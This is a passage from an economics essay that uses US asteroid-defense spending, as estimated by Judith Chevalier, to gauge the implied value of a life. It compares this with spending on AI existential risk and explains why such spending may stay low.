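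Asteroids offer a partial test, because scientists have estimated how often dangerous ones hit the Earth. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) puts the yearly chance of an impact that might end civilization at about 1 in 700,000. By her estimate, the US spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defense from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She uses a deliberately high total of $3 billion and guesses that the program has halved the danger. Those figures imply a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

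Her figure is rough. She counts an asteroid that destroys a single American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low. The guess that the danger has halved matters more, because the asteroid NASA deflected in its 2022 test was only large enough to destroy a city. If the program has done little about larger asteroids, the US may have paid far more per life than she calculates.

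If Chevalier is roughly right, a respectable probability and a working technology were not enough to raise spending to the level that standard prices imply. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small risks, or may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths. Countries also have reason to let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. All three explanations apply to AI, the last more strongly, because a country that holds back may also lose business to one that does not.

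Chevalier also reports that, as of September 2025, Congress and the president had kept up spending on asteroid defense in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. This is consistent with the idea that a number protects a program from cuts. But asteroid defense may also have kept its funding because no large industry stands to lose money when NASA tracks asteroids.
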